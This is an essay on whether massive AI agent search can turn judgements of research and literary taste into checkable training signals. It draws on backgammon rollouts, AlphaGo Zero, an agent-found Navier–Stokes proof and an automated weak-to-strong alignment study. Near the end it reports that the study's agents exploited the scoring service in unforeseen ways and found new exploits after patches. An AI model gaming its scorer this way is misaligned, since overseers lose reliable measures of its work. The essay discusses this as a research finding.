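# Whether large-scale AI search can make matters of taste checkable

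## What it takes to check a judgement

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training makes the model more likely to do what scored well. The method works best where a program can do the scoring, as in mathematics and programming. Programs can do much less of the scoring in matters of taste. Taste is the ability to choose well among options when no rule or immediate test settles which is better. People attribute it to scientists who pick the right problem and to editors who pick the right sentence.

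A research group has the staff and computing time for only one of two AI safety proposals. The first would build a detector that flags a language model's lies from its internal activity. The second would test whether the model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. A novelist must choose between two drafts of an opening paragraph. One starts with the weather on the morning of a funeral, and the other starts in the middle of a quarrel at the graveside. Experienced people would have an opinion on either choice within minutes, often a firm one, but nobody can look up the answer.

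An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools and reacting to results. Thousands of agents could try to check a judgement by carrying out both research proposals, continuing the novel from each opening and trying the results on simulated readers, or arguing the case for each option. The blog essay *what if we make research compute-bound?* (2026) describes the general hope that if agents explore many branches of a research problem in parallel, progress will depend on how much computing is available. People still supply the taste and the objectives, so the essay doesn't address whether search could make matters of taste checkable. Search means generating many candidates or lines of work, following them up and keeping the best by some score. A rollout is one option carried through to an outcome, in reality or in simulation. Search can produce any number of rollouts, but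 it needs a score to choose between them, and there is no such score for the two openings.

### Training against a checker

A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a reliable check, such as a unit test or a proof checker. Take a contest problem in mathematics whose answer key gives 42. The model writes, for instance, sixteen solutions. A program compares the last line of each with the key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If five match, the training raises the probability of the steps in those five, lowers that of the steps in the other eleven, and moves on to the next problem. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with the sign turned round so that higher is better, training maximises

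$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *y* is the model's attempt and *y\** is the ground truth, an answer that people accept as correct and can mark a judgement against. The first term is the average score over problems and attempts. The second measures how far the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, has drifted from a fixed reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the price of drifting. Nobody's opinion of the answer enters the formula once the key exists.

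When no program can score a model's output, developers usually train a second model on human preferences and use its scores to train the first, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They may also use a judge model, an AI model that scores or compares outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, favours a program wherever one is available, because it returns the same score every time at almost no cost and because a model cannot raise its score through flattery, as it can with a learned scorer. That last advantage depends on the program checking what developers actually want. A unit test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they care about, and wrong code can pass a weak set of tests.

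A checker also changes what makes training hard. With human preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the hard part is estimating a hidden quantity from noisy comparisons. With a checker, the hard part is finding any correct answer among an enormous number of possible responses, and more attempts directly help with that. This is why Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take people years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas.

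Forecasts for other tasks are more cautious. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had a little fundamental uncertainty about tasks that are hard to verify, such as a mission to Mars, a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still almost certain of success, because skill already carries over from checkable tasks to others. When Patel asked why verification then deserved so much emphasis, Amodei answered that skill might carry over only partially.

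The essay *Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* goes further and argues that the real bottleneck is models' lack of control over their own learning, rather than the missing check. On this account, people acquire literary and scientific judgement from noisy, incomplete feedback, so an outside reward need only anchor the learner's own sense of its progress. The case rests largely on analogies with human and animal learning, so it is a conjecture about training. Even if it is correct, someone still has to check whether a given model has acquired the taste.

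Human oversight runs into the same difficulty. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that verifiable rewards cannot measure progress on many questions in AI safety, such as those that involve forecasting the risks of future systems. An overseer who cannot check such work judges it by whether it looks good, and a model trained on those judgements learns to produce work that looks good. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from a member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, argues on these grounds that safety research may be slower to automate than capabilities research, where a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores. Overseers also cannot isolate the doubtful judgements and double-check them. An agent writing code for an experiment decides dozens of times what to plot or which odd patterns to mention, and a comment in *Scalable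 oversight at Resolution* says that subtle errors in these decisions could occur throughout the study.

### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a "verifier's law": the more readily people can verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
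2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks real quality closely.
5. Graded reward (Wei's "continuous reward"): one can rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

The "law" is a rule of thumb. Wei supports it by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them, but adds that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers had therefore already selected the solved benchmarks for checkability, which makes them weak evidence about how fast AI improves at other tasks. The five conditions are more convincing as a list of what a checker needs.

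More computing power is enough to make checking scalable. A thousand agents can test a thousand variants of a proposal in parallel, and simulated readers can assess opening paragraphs without fatigue.

Checking a judgement quickly is harder. Parallel work shortens an experiment only where one step does not have to wait for another, and some outcomes cannot be hurried. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. Citation counts and journal decisions also take years, as *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points out. But one can often do the slow work beforehand. An answer key makes a contest problem quick to mark, and a good set of test cases makes code quick to check. Similarly, agents could carry out several hundred research proposals once, at great expense, and record the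 results. Checking a guess about any of those proposals would then take a second. The records would cover only proposals that had been carried out, and whether a model trained on them would judge new ones well is an empirical question.

More compute can average out random errors in judgement, but not bias. Suppose a judge picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 101 such judges will be right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 judges favour long proposals, their errors coincide and the extra hundred verdicts add almost nothing. Rollouts have the same problem. If every agent makes the same mistake when building the lie detector, fifty failed runs would provide a good deal of evidence about the agents but very little about the idea.

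A graded reward is easy to make. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, so that a detector that works in 14 of 20 test settings scores 0.7. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) deals with instructions that no program can check exactly. It uses a language model to write a checklist from the request and a judge model to mark each item, so a partly successful response gets partial credit. One could also write a checklist for the opening of a novel, such as whether it introduces a character or raises a question, but a paragraph might satisfy every item and still be dull.

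Objective truth is the condition that compute cannot supply. Agents can produce undisputed facts, such as that the lie detector worked in 14 settings or that 62 of 100 readers wanted to turn the page. But producing these facts does not make everyone agree to base their judgement on them. A researcher may think the lie detector is the less important project even if it works, and the novelist may not want to please those 62 readers. Agents might bring people closer to agreement by debating which facts matter, but the agreement would then come from the people.

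### Slow answers and missing answers

A task can be hard to verify for several reasons. Sometimes a check exists but requires a lot of resources, or takes as much work as solving the problem did. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) separates such tasks from those that are easy to check. It excludes the beauty of poems and paintings from the verification problem, on the grounds that judgements of beauty rest largely on social norms and sentiment.

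In other cases the question is incomplete. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task "fully verifiable" when the question *x* alone fixes the answer *y*, and "ideally verifiable" when *x* and some missing context *c* together fix it (*y* = *g*(*x*, *c*)). Anyone who has *c* can then check the answer. The paper has a separate term for noise from subjective disagreement, and verifiable rewards are clean because that term is zero. Some of the quarrel over the two openings may well come from missing context. If the editors learned that the book was a comic thriller for commuters, most would probably drop the weather.

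A check can also be dangerous. To learn for certain whether a safety method controls a superintelligent AI, one would have to build the AI. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* stresses that a failed test would be the catastrophe the method was meant to prevent. More compute does not remove that risk, though it may make safer, less direct tests possible. Other tasks look uncheckable only because models do them badly. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

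All of these cases have an answer, but it is hard to find. Some judgements are different, and a thought experiment helps identify them. Suppose several competent teams carried out both research proposals and historians followed the consequences for twenty years. Suppose too that both versions of the novel were published, in two otherwise identical worlds, and every sale, review and reader's reaction was recorded. Would well-informed people still disagree about which option was better?

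More rollouts can reduce disagreement about what would happen, but not about what to value. They would settle much of the dispute over the proposals, because people would know whether the detector worked and who used it. Some disagreement would remain if one project had produced a dependable tool of narrow use and the other a surprising finding that nobody could apply, because people weigh usefulness and surprise differently. Far more of the dispute over the openings would remain. Someone who thinks the graveside quarrel is crude will not change that opinion on hearing that it sold better, and philosophers have long disputed whether anyone in such a disagreement is mistaken.

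### Three senses of taste

People use the word "taste" for both parts, sometimes in the same passage. *Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* defines it as the ability to judge whether long and uncertain projects will succeed, then says a few sentences later that there is no correct answer. But a prediction of success does have a correct answer once somebody has defined success, even if that answer comes late. It is safer to distinguish three senses of the word: forecasting which option will turn out well, matching an expert standard, and knowing what a particular person likes.

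| Sense of taste | The two research proposals | The two opening paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Which will give the larger improvement on a named test within a year? | Which will keep more readers to the end of the first chapter? |
| Expert standard | Which would a panel of experienced safety researchers choose? | Which would a panel of experienced fiction editors choose? |
| Personal liking | Which does this researcher want to spend two years on? | Which does this novelist, or this reader, prefer? |

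Every question in the table can be checked, by waiting for the outcome, polling the panel or asking the person. Each question is narrower than "which is better?", and their answers can differ. Einstein's special relativity required giving up universal time, which physicists had treated as self-evident, so a panel of the day might have rated that choice poorly even though a forecaster with enough foresight would have rated it highly. Agents can sometimes use compute to bring about the outcome that settles a forecast, but for the other two kinds of question they can only predict what people would answer. Even a model that predicted the editors' answers perfectly would not show that the editors were right.

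Research taste is taste in choosing research problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Studies measure it against different standards. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can identify the safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) takes its standard from the papers that research communities cited and the ideas they pursued. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) measures forecasts of which experiments are worth running, made before their results are known. A model that scores high on one of these tests may not score high on the others.

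Research taste can also be divided by the size of the decision. *TastyBench*, an early attempt at a benchmark, describes choosing a problem or noticing that an anomaly deserves a closer look as strategic, and designing an experiment or interpreting an ambiguous result as tactical. The choice between the two proposals is strategic. Tactical taste is easier to check because the goal is already fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, hold the research problem constant and measure how much compute a model uses over successive experiments to reach a given score. Reaching an expert's score with half the expert's compute counts as twice the taste. No comparable measure is available for the choice of problem, so *TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations, a proxy it calls flawed. It also lists as an open question how closely tactical and strategic taste are correlated,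 so a model that designs efficient experiments may still choose dull problems.

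## The argument that long search can settle questions of judgement

A researcher who prefers the lie detector to the test of unwatched behaviour is partly making a prediction, namely that the detector would turn out to be the more useful project. The case for settling such preferences by search starts from that prediction and has four premises:

1. Many judgements of taste are quick forecasts of how an option would turn out.
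2. Enough agents, with enough compute, can carry the options through to an outcome.
3. The outcomes then mark the forecasts as right or wrong.
4. A model that trains on many marked forecasts will forecast better, even for options that nobody has carried out.

If all four hold, the results of slow, compute-intensive search can serve as ground truth for training a model to judge quickly and with little compute. The trained model would have a value function, which quickly estimates how well a position or plan will turn out without playing it through. After learning from the records of several hundred finished proposals, the model could rank a new one in a second.

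Without the word "many", the first premise would make the stronger claim that enough search can settle questions of taste in general. People mostly imply this stronger claim rather than state it. The essay *what if we make research compute-bound?* argues that computers should run far more of the scientific method, but it calls taste the efficiency of the whole procedure and warns that a bad research loop could use unlimited compute and learn nothing. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to the third and fourth premises in a reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online argument about how far research taste could improve. Greenblatt suggests training AIs to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, then using the predictions to decide which experiments to run. The proposal concerns experiments with measurable results and leaves open which results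 are worth having.

### Disputed moves in backgammon

Search has already settled some disputes of judgement in board games. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. An opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 gives the player a 1 to use, and for about thirty years nearly all experts used it to "slot", which means moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where it stands alone. The opponent would often hit this checker, but after a miss the player could quickly build a strong position. The cautious alternative was to "split" the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

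Nobody could calculate which move was better, so experts relied on a feel for when to be bold. A player has about 20 legal moves for each of 21 possible dice combinations, so the number of continuations grows several hundredfold with every turn.

A backgammon rollout tests by repeated play a move that players would otherwise judge by feel. A computer sets up the position after each candidate move and plays it to the end thousands of times with different dice, choosing the moves for both sides. A win counts for one, two or three points depending on its size, and the average result is the position's "equity". In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published rollouts by TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro had built at IBM, showing that slotting was inferior. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a few top players then tried splitting and did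 well in tournaments, and that slotting almost disappeared. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports that later rollouts confirmed the result for all three rolls, although slotting reappeared for the 2-1 roll in 2006.

Another case involved a move in the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, one that players of the time would have rejected on principle. An extensive rollout put TD-Gammon's move ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, and most experts accepted the result. A model trained to match the expert standard of 1988 would have learned Sylvester's move.

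These verdicts took a lot of computation. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) notes that the best candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points. If single games scatter by roughly one point around their average, the average of *N* games has a standard error of about 1/√*N*. For 10,000 games that is 0.01, as large as the difference between the moves, so choosing one move could take hundreds of thousands of simulated games. Tesauro and Galperin cut this to tens of thousands by dropping hopeless candidates early, but the computer still had to make about a million quick decisions to make one careful decision.

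Rollouts improved weak programs as well as strong ones. Tesauro and Galperin measured how much equity several programs lost per decision on about 800 test positions, first when each program chose moves by its own quick judgement and then when it chose them by rollouts in which it played both sides.

| Program | Loss with quick judgement | Loss with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
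| Simple network with deliberate noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Simple network | 0.0400 | 0.0124 |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Small multi-layer network | 0.0152 | 0.0032 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

They estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 on the same test. The test was scored against TD-Gammon's own rollouts, so TD-Gammon's score in the last row may be flattering. In actual games, which gave a separate check, the noisy network without rollouts played at about the level of a human beginner and lost to TD-Gammon by 0.65 points per game. With rollouts, it lost by only 0.02.

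This supports the second premise, because the agents that carry out the options need not be experts, but they do need some competence. Rollouts improved the random player, but it was still three times worse than the simple network without rollouts.

A weak player can compare two options reliably because its mistakes tend to affect both. Tesauro explains TD-Gammon's quick judgement similarly. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, yet it could choose between moves that differed by much less. Moves from the same position lead to similar boards, so the network misjudged them by about the same amount and the errors cancelled. Experts in the 1990s therefore trusted rollouts by mediocre programs for most ordinary moves, but trusted them less for decisions about doubling the stakes. The two research proposals are much less alike than two backgammon moves, so agents that are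 good at training detectors and bad at designing behavioural tests would favour the detector, however many took part.

### From outcomes to quick judgement

TD-Gammon also bears on the fourth premise, because it learned its quick judgement from results. The program played against itself, starting with random moves. After each move it shifted its estimates for earlier positions towards its estimate for the new one:

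$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *w* is the network's adjustable weights, *Y<sub>t</sub>* is its estimate of the outcome at step *t*, and α is the size of the correction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction applies to earlier estimates. At the end of a game the actual result replaces *Y<sub>t+1</sub>*, so information about who won gradually spreads back to the opening.

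Tesauro had previously built Neurogammon, a network that learned from recorded expert games. A network given only the positions of the checkers matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself, and one that was also given Neurogammon's hand-designed features clearly surpassed it. In a 40-game session against Robertie, TD-Gammon 2.1 lost by one point. Kit Woolsey, another of the world's best players, analysed dozens of its games. He told Tesauro that humans could still beat it where careful calculation decided the matter, but that its judgement in vague positions, a skill very close to taste, was far better than his own.

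Tesauro and Galperin proposed training a network directly on rollout results. *PureTD* (2026), a paper on backgammon programs, says that later engines typically surpassed TD-Gammon through more specialised training of this kind, refining their estimates on averaged rollouts.

In 2017 DeepMind applied the same idea to Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned from the rules and from games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a list of probabilities, **p**, for the possible moves, and a value, *v*, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

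Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each followed a promising line of play until it reached a new position, and the network then estimated that position's value. Moves that kept looking good received more visits, and the visit counts gave an improved list of probabilities, **π**. The program played a move from this list and carried on until the game ended with a winner, *z*. Training then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

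$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network's value for a position to predict the result of the game. If the network gave a position the value 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term trains the network's initial move probabilities to match the output of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 5 percent and the search raised it to 60 percent, training moves the network's probability towards 60 percent. The last term keeps the weights small. The improved network then guided the next round of search. A larger version of the program repeated this over 29 million games in about 40 days.

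Silver and colleagues compared the finished network with and without search on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The network scored 3,055 when it played the move with the highest probability without searching, and 5,185 with search. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points implies winning odds of more than 200,000 to 1, but far too few games were played to test that figure.

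The bare network nevertheless scored 3,055 points, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 with the help of search. Training had therefore turned much of what search found into quick judgement, but search at the moment of decision still added a great deal. A value function for research proposals is meant to avoid carrying out every option, so the fair comparison is with the bare network.

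AlphaGo Zero also repeated TD-Gammon's result about expert standards. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it at Go within a day of training.

### What games supply

Games meet conditions that most other fields do not:

- **A simulator.** The rules of backgammon are the whole environment, so a computer can play out a position exactly. Tesauro and Galperin named this as the main requirement of their method. Experiments on AI models come closer to it than most research does, since they also run on computers. A simulated reader of the two openings is only a model of a person, and its errors enter the result.
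- **A final score.** The rules determine who won and by how much. The two safety proposals would each produce a set of findings, and someone would have to decide how to add them up.
- **Short episodes.** A backgammon game between people lasts 50 to 60 moves, and even random players finish within several thousand. A line of research can take years, and its main benefit may come through later work by other people.
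- **A fixed goal.** Winning meant the same thing before and after experts gave up slotting. In research, a surprising finding can change what people want to know, and a novel can change what its readers enjoy.

AlphaGo Zero could begin without any taste because the final score of every game correctly identified the winner. Even its first games, which it played at random, produced useful information. Agents doing research, however, need some taste to begin with, because random experiments would mostly produce records that are not worth learning from.

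Tesauro foresaw part of this problem in 1995, noting that a learner in a financial market, for instance, may have only a fixed amount of historical data, whereas a game program can generate as much experience as it needs. He also warned that in games without dice, a program learning from self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well against itself. Similarly, agents that wrote the openings of novels and also played the readers could produce openings that pleased all the simulated readers without pleasing any real ones.

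### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

A result in mathematics shows what search can achieve when the answer can be checked. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that they can. They showed that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

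OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company divided its agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others tried to disprove this. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

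Lean verified the result, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this formal check gave mathematicians confidence in it. Without a checker, they would have had to judge a difficult 166-page manuscript by reading it, and agreement among ten thousand agents would have been a poor substitute for the formal check.

People made several of the strategic choices. OpenAI launched the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and such rumours are valuable guidance about which problems to try. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents there from the other problems. They also used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them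 on.

How much guidance came from outside the company is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on these problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's proof followed a similar method but denied that the pair's work had influenced it. If Buckmaster is right, human mathematicians made the most important judgement in the project, the choice of approach. If Bubeck is right, the agents found a good approach themselves, and the run is better evidence that search can partly substitute for taste.

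The proof checker also could not assess whether the proof was valuable. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought that it could advance the field after serious rewriting. A mathematician who values proofs for their insight could accept every line of this one and still prefer a different proof.

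The run suggests a way to apply the four premises to mathematics. The agents must have made thousands of judgements about which ideas to pursue, and the finished proof shows which ideas worked. Someone could train a value function on such records, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from finished games. Labelling ideas as failures would be harder, because an abandoned approach might also have worked with another week of effort.

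### Feedback that takes years

Sceptics often reply that the value of research takes too long to become clear. They argue that even peer review cannot establish how much an idea matters, and that only time and the idea's effect on the world can show this. If so, judge models, human preferences and simulated research communities would all be poor substitutes, and AI would take correspondingly longer to do independent research.

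Greenblatt's proposal answers part of this objection. An experiment on a small language model may finish within an hour and give fairly clean feedback. A model can practise predicting the results of tens of thousands of these experiments, far more than a human researcher can. It could then skip experiments whose results it can already predict and run the most informative ones. Greenblatt thinks training very good research taste might be "somewhat tricky" but probably not that hard.

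Whether this works for larger choices depends on how well skill at tactical judgements carries over to strategic ones. An experiment can quickly test a tactical prediction, such as that a lie detector will reach 80 percent accuracy, but not a strategic one, such as that lie detectors will matter to AI safety in ten years. Agents have begun to run whole experiments in alignment research, which makes some of the quicker forecasts testable.

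### Taste that goes out of date

Another objection is that even if agents could acquire research taste, it might not last. A contributor to the online debate about automated research describes taste as rules of thumb, learned from experience with experiments, that become less useful as knowledge advances, because each discovery takes researchers a little further from the cases on which they formed their intuitions. Experts who move to another field almost always have to become familiar with it before they can contribute. On this account, an AI that read every textbook and interviewed every expert would get a single boost that wears off, though nobody knows how quickly.

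A value function for AI safety proposals might be trained on three hundred projects on this year's models and then be used to score proposals for models with a different design, in which the signs of lying are different. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules stay the same.

The natural reply is that agents can keep running new projects and could share what they learn directly, so that together they see far more experiments than any person sees in a career. Whether this works depends on how fast agents gain taste and how fast it goes out of date. Suppose that agents add *g* units of taste a year and that a fraction *δ* of the existing stock goes out of date each year. The stock then levels off at *g*/*δ*. Doubling the number of experiments doubles *g*, and with it the final level, provided *δ* stays the same. But more experiments also move the frontier faster, which could raise *δ*.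 If *δ* also doubles, the final level doesn't change. The disagreement is largely about the values of *g* and *δ*, and nobody has a good measurement of either for research taste.

### Diminishing returns and the "Tastularity"

The same contributor expects longer deliberation to help less and less. An agent that thinks about a proposal for a thousand hours without new evidence soon runs out of things to learn by thinking. On this view, good taste is more likely to come from making many more experimental observations or learning more from each one.

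Backgammon supports the general point even though it has a perfect simulator. Halving the error of a rollout takes four times as many games. Tesauro and Galperin also tested shortened rollouts, which stop after a few moves and use the network's estimate of the position reached. With TD-Gammon's network, spending 65 seconds on a move instead of 18 reduced the average loss from 0.0027 to 0.0018, so more than three times the computing time removed about a third of the remaining loss.

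*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives a reason to expect that research taste can improve a great deal. It defines research taste as the set of skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment. The best human researchers may have about ten times as much of it as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience differ very little. The paper argues that if such small differences have such large effects, humans are probably far from the limit, and AI systems that differ from humans much more could have far better taste. These systems would need fewer experiments to make the same progress, and in the extreme case they could work from existing results alone. The "Tastularity" would occur if AI researchers used their taste to improve their taste and each doubling of taste took less time than the one before.

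The weak point is the estimate of human differences. Scientific success also reflects luck, funding, good colleagues and early recognition that attracts more of all three, so a tenfold difference in achievement need not mean a tenfold difference in taste. A high ceiling also does not guarantee that successive improvements will come faster. Greenblatt replied that the argument might raise the returns to better algorithms somewhat, but said he had no strong view on how much taste contributes. He roughly guessed that the effect on AI research labour would equal the improvement in algorithms raised to the power 1.3 instead of 1.0, so a doubling would be worth about 2.5 times the labour instead of twice.

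The Tastularity argument has another gap, because it relies on someone being able to tell when an AI's taste has doubled. Learning per experiment can be measured when the goal is fixed, such as a benchmark score. But researchers who disagree about what is worth learning would also disagree about whether the doubling had happened.

### Attempts too poor to grade

The best case that some tasks look uncheckable only because the attempts are still poor comes from the study of 12 models on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The models had to write code for an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety through debate. In the experiment, a small image classifier learns to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two debaters then take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each plans its moves with the kind of tree search that Go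 programs use.

The study listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts. GPT-3's code soon strayed from the task. GPT-4 implemented neither the classifier nor the debate correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo often filled the difficult parts with placeholders. One of o1's attempts was the first to contain a real search tree and debate. Later models such as o3 came close but made subtle mistakes. In one case, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

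A pass-or-fail test would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5, when the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The author suggests that judgements of research ideas could be following the same course, with steady progress that goes unnoticed until researchers find the ideas useful.

That is possible, but the reproduction task had a known target, unlike the choice between two proposals. The 2018 paper had already fixed what a correct experiment would contain, so the author could write the 14 requirements without settling any dispute about taste. Better attempts made it easier to see how far each model had got towards that target. Better research proposals might even make choosing harder, since two excellent proposals are more difficult to choose between than a good one and a bad one.

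## Testing research judgement by running the experiments

The direct way to choose between two good proposals is to carry out both, and in AI research, agents can now do much of the work. Three studies from 2026 assessed judgement, or taste in the forecast sense, against how actual research went. Baig and colleagues, by contrast, ran none of the proposals in their TASTE benchmark.

### Nine agents on one problem

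In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model label the training data for a strong one. Many of the labels are wrong, and the problem is to find a training method that lets the strong model do better than the weak one.

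Success on this problem has a number, the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{score of the weakly taught student}-\text{score of the weak teacher}}{\text{score of a student taught with correct labels}-\text{score of the weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student taught with correct labels is right 80 percent of the time. A method that brings a student taught with the teacher's labels to 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

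The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Both models were small, so one training run took less than two hours. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each worked in a separate computing environment. They proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments, and posted their code and findings for the others to read. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a scoring service, which returned the PGR.

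Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

The gap between the humans' 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage in judgement. The humans tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents could also request a score as often as they liked, so the test data gradually became part of the development process. They exploited the scoring set-up in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ways after the researchers patched it. This is a small case of overoptimisation, in which selecting for a proxy improves the proxy more than the quality it is meant to measure.

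The study does show that agents can produce results for checking a research forecast. Five of the methods it describes scored 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. The highest-scoring of the five used a signal in the student's internal activity to indicate which answers were true, and gave more weight to training examples where that signal agreed with the teacher. The lowest-scoring treated labels as reliable when the student learned the examples easily. A researcher could have ranked the five descriptions beforehand and then compared the ranking with the scores.

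The authors' expectations would not have done very well as forecasts, because they report that the agents succeeded in many directions the authors had expected to fail. They don't say how many, or how often a direction they had favoured turned out badly, so readers can't calculate a success rate for their forecasts.

The agents also recorded their failures, which published papers usually leave out. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to train later agents. A value function for research would need such records, because a model trained only on successes cannot learn to recognise an unpromising idea.

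### The same idea on other data

A forecast that a method will work is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks the method has to work on. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods discovered on the chat data to two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at code.

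They then tried one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using the systems that train Anthropic's commercial models. The best version improved the score on held-out data by half a point, which was within the noise. The method needs a model that has fairly clear preferences between replies before training, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of asking for the preferences and suspect it was a poor one, so a better attempt might still succeed.

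Someone who had picked this method as promising would therefore have been right about a four-billion-parameter model and, so far, wrong about a commercial one. Model size can also change which directions look good. Methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed in the experiments, but the authors think they might work on more capable models. If so, a value function trained on experiments with small models would learn to reject directions that are worth pursuing on large ones.

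### Diversity in place of taste

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without assigning them starting directions. This team improved more slowly than the one whose agents were each given a different direction, and it finished with a lower PGR. The undirected agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

To measure the crowding, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

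$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

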